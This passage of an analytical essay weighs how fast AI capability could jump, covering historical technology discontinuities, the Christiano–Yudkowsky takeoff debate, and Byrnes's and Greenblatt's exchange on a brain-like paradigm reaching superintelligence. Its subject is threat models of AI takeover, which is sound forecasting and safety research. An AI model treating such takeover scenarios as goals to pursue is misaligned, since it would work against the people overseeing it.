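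Kwa made the same argument about AI. On a graph of language models' prediction error over time, he saw the slope change by less than a factor of two when transformers replaced LSTMs. A takeover within a year of the discovery, after eight years of little progress, would require the slope to change by a factor of about eight. He thought it more likely that a new architecture would appear in 2027, pass the transformer in 2029, and then make AI improve 1.5 to 2 times as fast. He gave a 50% chance that a big architectural innovation, if one comes, will change only the slope.

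Ruthenis replied that he had been arguing about design. He explained that performance improves smoothly because a new approach starts out very bad, people tinker with prototypes, and it becomes commercially viable once it is marginally better than the old one. He considered it a separate question whether AGI would arrive with a leap in ability, and he preferred to answer it by reasoning about AI directly instead of comparing it with past technologies. Because his one-year forecast doesn't depend on precedents such as cars and refrigerators, Kwa's history can't refute it.

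Kwa's factor of eight also depends on the assumption that takeover is about eight years of ordinary progress away. If it is twenty years away, the factor is twenty. His graph plots prediction error, which can fall smoothly while a model goes from failing at a job to doing it well.

More recent evidence on design favors Ruthenis. Kwa, who cited the 21 innovations that cut a small model's training time, had argued that AI advances through many small improvements. Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The innovations they tested in small experiments accounted for less than a factor of 10, and they estimated that the rest in the literature added less than another factor of 10. According to *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's summary of its own research, most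 of the gain came from changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computation. The biggest was the move from LSTMs to transformers. One abrupt change of design thus seems to have produced gradual improvement as developers trained larger models.

### How often trends have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) examined 38 historical trends from about 21 areas for sudden jumps. It measured the size of each jump, or discontinuity, by how many years early the progress came. For example, if a trend had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, an invention that takes it to 800 today brings 100 years of progress in 5, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. A discontinuity counted as large if it was at least 100 years, and as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly didn't belong to it.

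Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 (32%) had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all of the large, robust jumps:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
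| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| R-7 ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
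| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The 32% figure is too high for technology in general because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) collected around ninety suggestions of possibly discontinuous changes, many from the public, and therefore treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count of 50 technologies, found big discontinuities in 12 of them (24%). If a third of those would also count as large and robust, as its author supposes, the rate falls to 8%.

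A change of technology was neither necessary nor sufficient for a jump. The telegraph, the airplane, the atomic bomb and the missile each replaced something that worked on a different principle. But the jumps made by the Great Eastern, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, and the Paris Gun came from building an existing technology larger. In telecommunications, the researchers measured bandwidth multiplied by distance and found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate between 1840 and 2015, although the industry adopted several new technologies, including optical fiber.

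Kwa's claim about rockets holds up. The R-7 could carry a weapon across the Atlantic at about 10,000 knots, while the fastest aircraft in the data, from 1945, managed 288. The V-2 rocket of 1942 reached an altitude 120 years ahead of the trend, but AI Impacts didn't find that trend clear enough to include the V-2 among the ten events, and the Paris Gun had made a bigger jump. Kwa's claim about cars is harder to check. Land speed records show no jump of more than ten years when treated as one linear trend, but they cover the fastest vehicles in the world, not ordinary journeys. AI Impacts has no data on refrigeration, though the prices in New Orleans fit his account.

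The same data are less kind to the idea that slopes seldom change by a factor of eight:

| Trend | Rate before | Rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced, around the invention of printing | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years | 2.4 times |
| Airspeed record, from 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 times |
| Superconducting temperature, from 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | 14 times |
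| Land speed record, with jet engines | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 times |

These are again selected cases, and the last one followed a period in which the record had hardly changed. But they show that a trend can become eight times as steep, even in a field as well funded as military aviation.

The AI trends in the study were smoother. The rating of the best chess program had no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. Nor did AlexNet cause one in image recognition. The winning error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points the year before, and AlexNet cut it by 10.5, which is a little over four years of progress in one. (A trend drawn through two earlier contests is not much of a trend.)

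Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides a newer case. It fits several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability. On three of them, the best fit was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, a programming test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI warns that other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, and that the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. Still, this change in training method, which left LLMs in place, apparently steepened the trend more than Kwa thinks the transformer did.

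AI Impacts' frequencies are of little help in judging Ruthenis's scenario, because the study's cutoffs for discontinuities are in years of progress and AI moves fast. Eight years of progress in one year is a discontinuity of seven years, which is too small for the study to count as even moderate. In AI, a jump of that size could be enough for a takeover, even though it would look minor in the history of bridges.

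### Thresholds

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains why some of the jumps happened. Airplanes improved steadily from 1903, but they couldn't compete with ocean liners until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright Flyer's top speed was 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liners averaged in 1909, so if it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. By the time an airplane did cross in 1919, it was about four times as fast as a liner. The record jumped because it reflected years of steady improvement all at once, when airplanes gained enough range to make the crossing.

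Ballistic missiles had even less chance of starting with a slow Atlantic crossing. A missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. Grace calculates that it needs about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. She points out that someone tracking rocket speeds in the years before could have predicted the jump.

A successor to LLMs might have a threshold of this kind. World models and agents that learn only from experience can't yet do office work, so their progress doesn't appear on the tests that LLM developers care about. If such a system came to use language well, its first scores on those tests might be far above the bottom. Forecasters could avoid surprise by measuring its abilities before then, as Grace suggests for rockets, but they would have to guess correctly which ability corresponds to range.

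### Christiano and Yudkowsky

AI safety researchers were arguing about sudden takeovers well before LLMs were widely used. Paul Christiano, then best known for his alignment research at OpenAI, set out the gradual view in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long predicted a sudden rise to superintelligence, answered the essay line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the published record of a long discussion.

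Christiano argues that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one. The slightly worse one would already be extremely valuable, so people would build and use it, and it would transform the world almost as much. He made this precise by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Growth would then average about 19% a year over those four years before it reaches 100%.

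Yudkowsky accepted that there will be a precursor but thought it might not matter. An almost critical nuclear pile preceded the first critical one by only an hour and produced no useful power. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower. He thought AlphaGo added little to earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in computer Go. His main example was the human brain. Chimpanzees, he said, have at least 95% of our brain's machinery but far less than 10% of our effect on the world.

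Christiano had already addressed the chimpanzee example. He argued that evolution did not select apes for usefulness, so their usefulness could change abruptly while the traits it did select for changed smoothly. AI developers, however, are trying to make AI useful, and they earn money from every partial success. Yudkowsky replied that this is a reason AI might differ from evolution, but it doesn't show that it will. He added that evolution at least proves that a small change in a brain can produce many new abilities at once.

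Christiano's argument is the economic version of the max formula. Both hold only if people can use the challenger when it is only slightly better. The airplane met this condition in some markets but not on Atlantic routes. So the general argument about precursors can't settle the matter for AI, and it is more useful to debate whether half-finished versions of a particular new paradigm would be good for anything.

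### Byrnes's case for a sudden takeoff

Byrnes thinks early systems built on a new paradigm would be good for very little. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates that getting from a new paradigm that seems irrelevant to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research (30 is fifteen researchers working for two years) and at most two years. By contrast, he says, the LLM-based scenario *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same gap.

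LLMs get most of their power from imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, in Byrnes's view, limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did with board games. To attract attention, it would have to do intellectual work that LLMs can't, which gets harder as LLMs improve. Byrnes can't think of an obstacle that would let a system get that far but stop it from reaching superintelligence. He says AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to become far better than any human.

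He argues that anyone who expects a gradual takeoff has to name a bottleneck that would let the new paradigm do impressive things but hold it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. If researchers got stuck, they could also consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers for tricks the brain uses. In his most extreme case, the system starts doing impressive things and reaches superintelligence within the same week, during a single training run. He expects developers to work on improving the system instead of selling it, so superintelligence might arrive before anyone had used the new paradigm for ordinary work.

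### Greenblatt's reply

Replying in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he expects researchers to have a weaker, less efficient version of the paradigm first and to combine it with LLMs, so its early gains would add to existing trends. They would also run it on very large clusters, because an inefficient version would first be worth using there. He expects a system trained on a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

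He is not persuaded that a simple idea must be quick to develop. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, but developing them took many years of research. He suggests that the bottleneck is efficiency. The first version to match top human experts might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take a while.

Greenblatt also questions the lesson from board games. Programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go, and early ones did well with the help of human examples and rules of thumb. For the top of the human range, he uses the training record of AlphaGo Zero, Silver's self-taught Go program. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its rating rose from 2400, about the level of the thousandth-best human, to 4000, somewhat above the best. Over that period, the total computation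 used grew a little under threefold, and the program gained perhaps 1.9 standard deviations of human ability.

He considers 2 to 4 standard deviations of improvement for each tenfold increase in computation a fair range. A skilled player is about 2 standard deviations above the median, and he puts "strongly superhuman" at 7.5, a gap of 5.5. He estimates that closing this gap takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. The 2-to-4 range works out to 24 to 560 times, but the inputs are too imprecise for the difference to matter. He cautions that comparing hours within one run can make progress look too fast, and for AI in general he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top humans. At that rate, closing the whole gap would take about 38,000 times as much computation.

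Byrnes's main answer was that he expects a hybrid that includes imitation to be no better than an LLM. When an LLM sees people say something in a certain context during pretraining, it learns to say the same thing in that context. A person who hears a sentence they don't understand says "huh?" instead, and Byrnes thinks that forcing them to repeat it would make them learn worse. Greenblatt replied that people do learn from what others say and do, and that developers need only find some way to use human data, even if the brain's algorithm doesn't use it that way.

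Byrnes then compared LLMs to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt seems right that this comparison hurts Byrnes's case. It suggests that LLMs would first automate a large share of human work, and the new paradigm would then overtake the best humans over a year or two, using enormous amounts of computation. That would be fast, but it would not be a surprise from a small group with a few chips.

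Another commenter argued that because natural selection works by small steps, the brain's algorithm probably consists of many innovations, perhaps twenty, each useful when it appeared. On this view, researchers who had found only some of them might have a system that was about as capable as an unskilled worker, or one that was very expensive to run. Byrnes replied that a system missing some of the pieces wouldn't be able to do anything LLMs can't. Both could be right, since an innovation can help an animal survive without making an AI system useful enough for customers to choose it over an LLM.

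### What the history of LLMs adds

Greenblatt's point about efficiency led Byrnes to study how much LLM algorithms had improved, which he reports in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He describes two schools of thought. One holds that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency possible with their data and hardware. The other holds that each method allows a long series of improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and together reduce computation by orders of magnitude. A sudden takeoff is much more plausible if the first school is right.

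Byrnes, relying heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, concludes that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself and well-chosen training settings, have saved less than a factor of 10 since 2018. He roughly attributes a factor of 3 to mixtures of experts, under 1.5 to five smaller changes together, and 2 to everything Gundlach and colleagues left out, which multiply to 9. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat cost $73 to train, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 GPT-2 cost in 2019. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better data 8, better learning algorithms 5 and software optimization 2.5.

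Byrnes expects a brain-like system to depend much less on data and need so little computation that researchers could test ideas far more quickly than LLM developers can. If so, the slow parts of LLM history wouldn't repeat. But he says he wrote the post quickly, is not remotely an expert on the topic, and doesn't regard the analogy as strong evidence. His total leaves out methods for handling long texts, which he considers very important but can't quantify, and reinforcement learning, which he doesn't think can be measured as efficiency. Developers needed years to work those out, and a new paradigm might need its own equivalents.

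The answer then depends largely on how much computation the first impressive version needs. Byrnes thinks researchers might use about ten data-center chips. Greenblatt's upper figure of 300 times as much would be 3,000 chips, which a well-funded company could put to work almost immediately. If the first impressive version needed 100,000 chips, 300 times as much would be 30 million. With training budgets growing fourfold a year, that increase would take about four years, or less if researchers made the algorithm more efficient.
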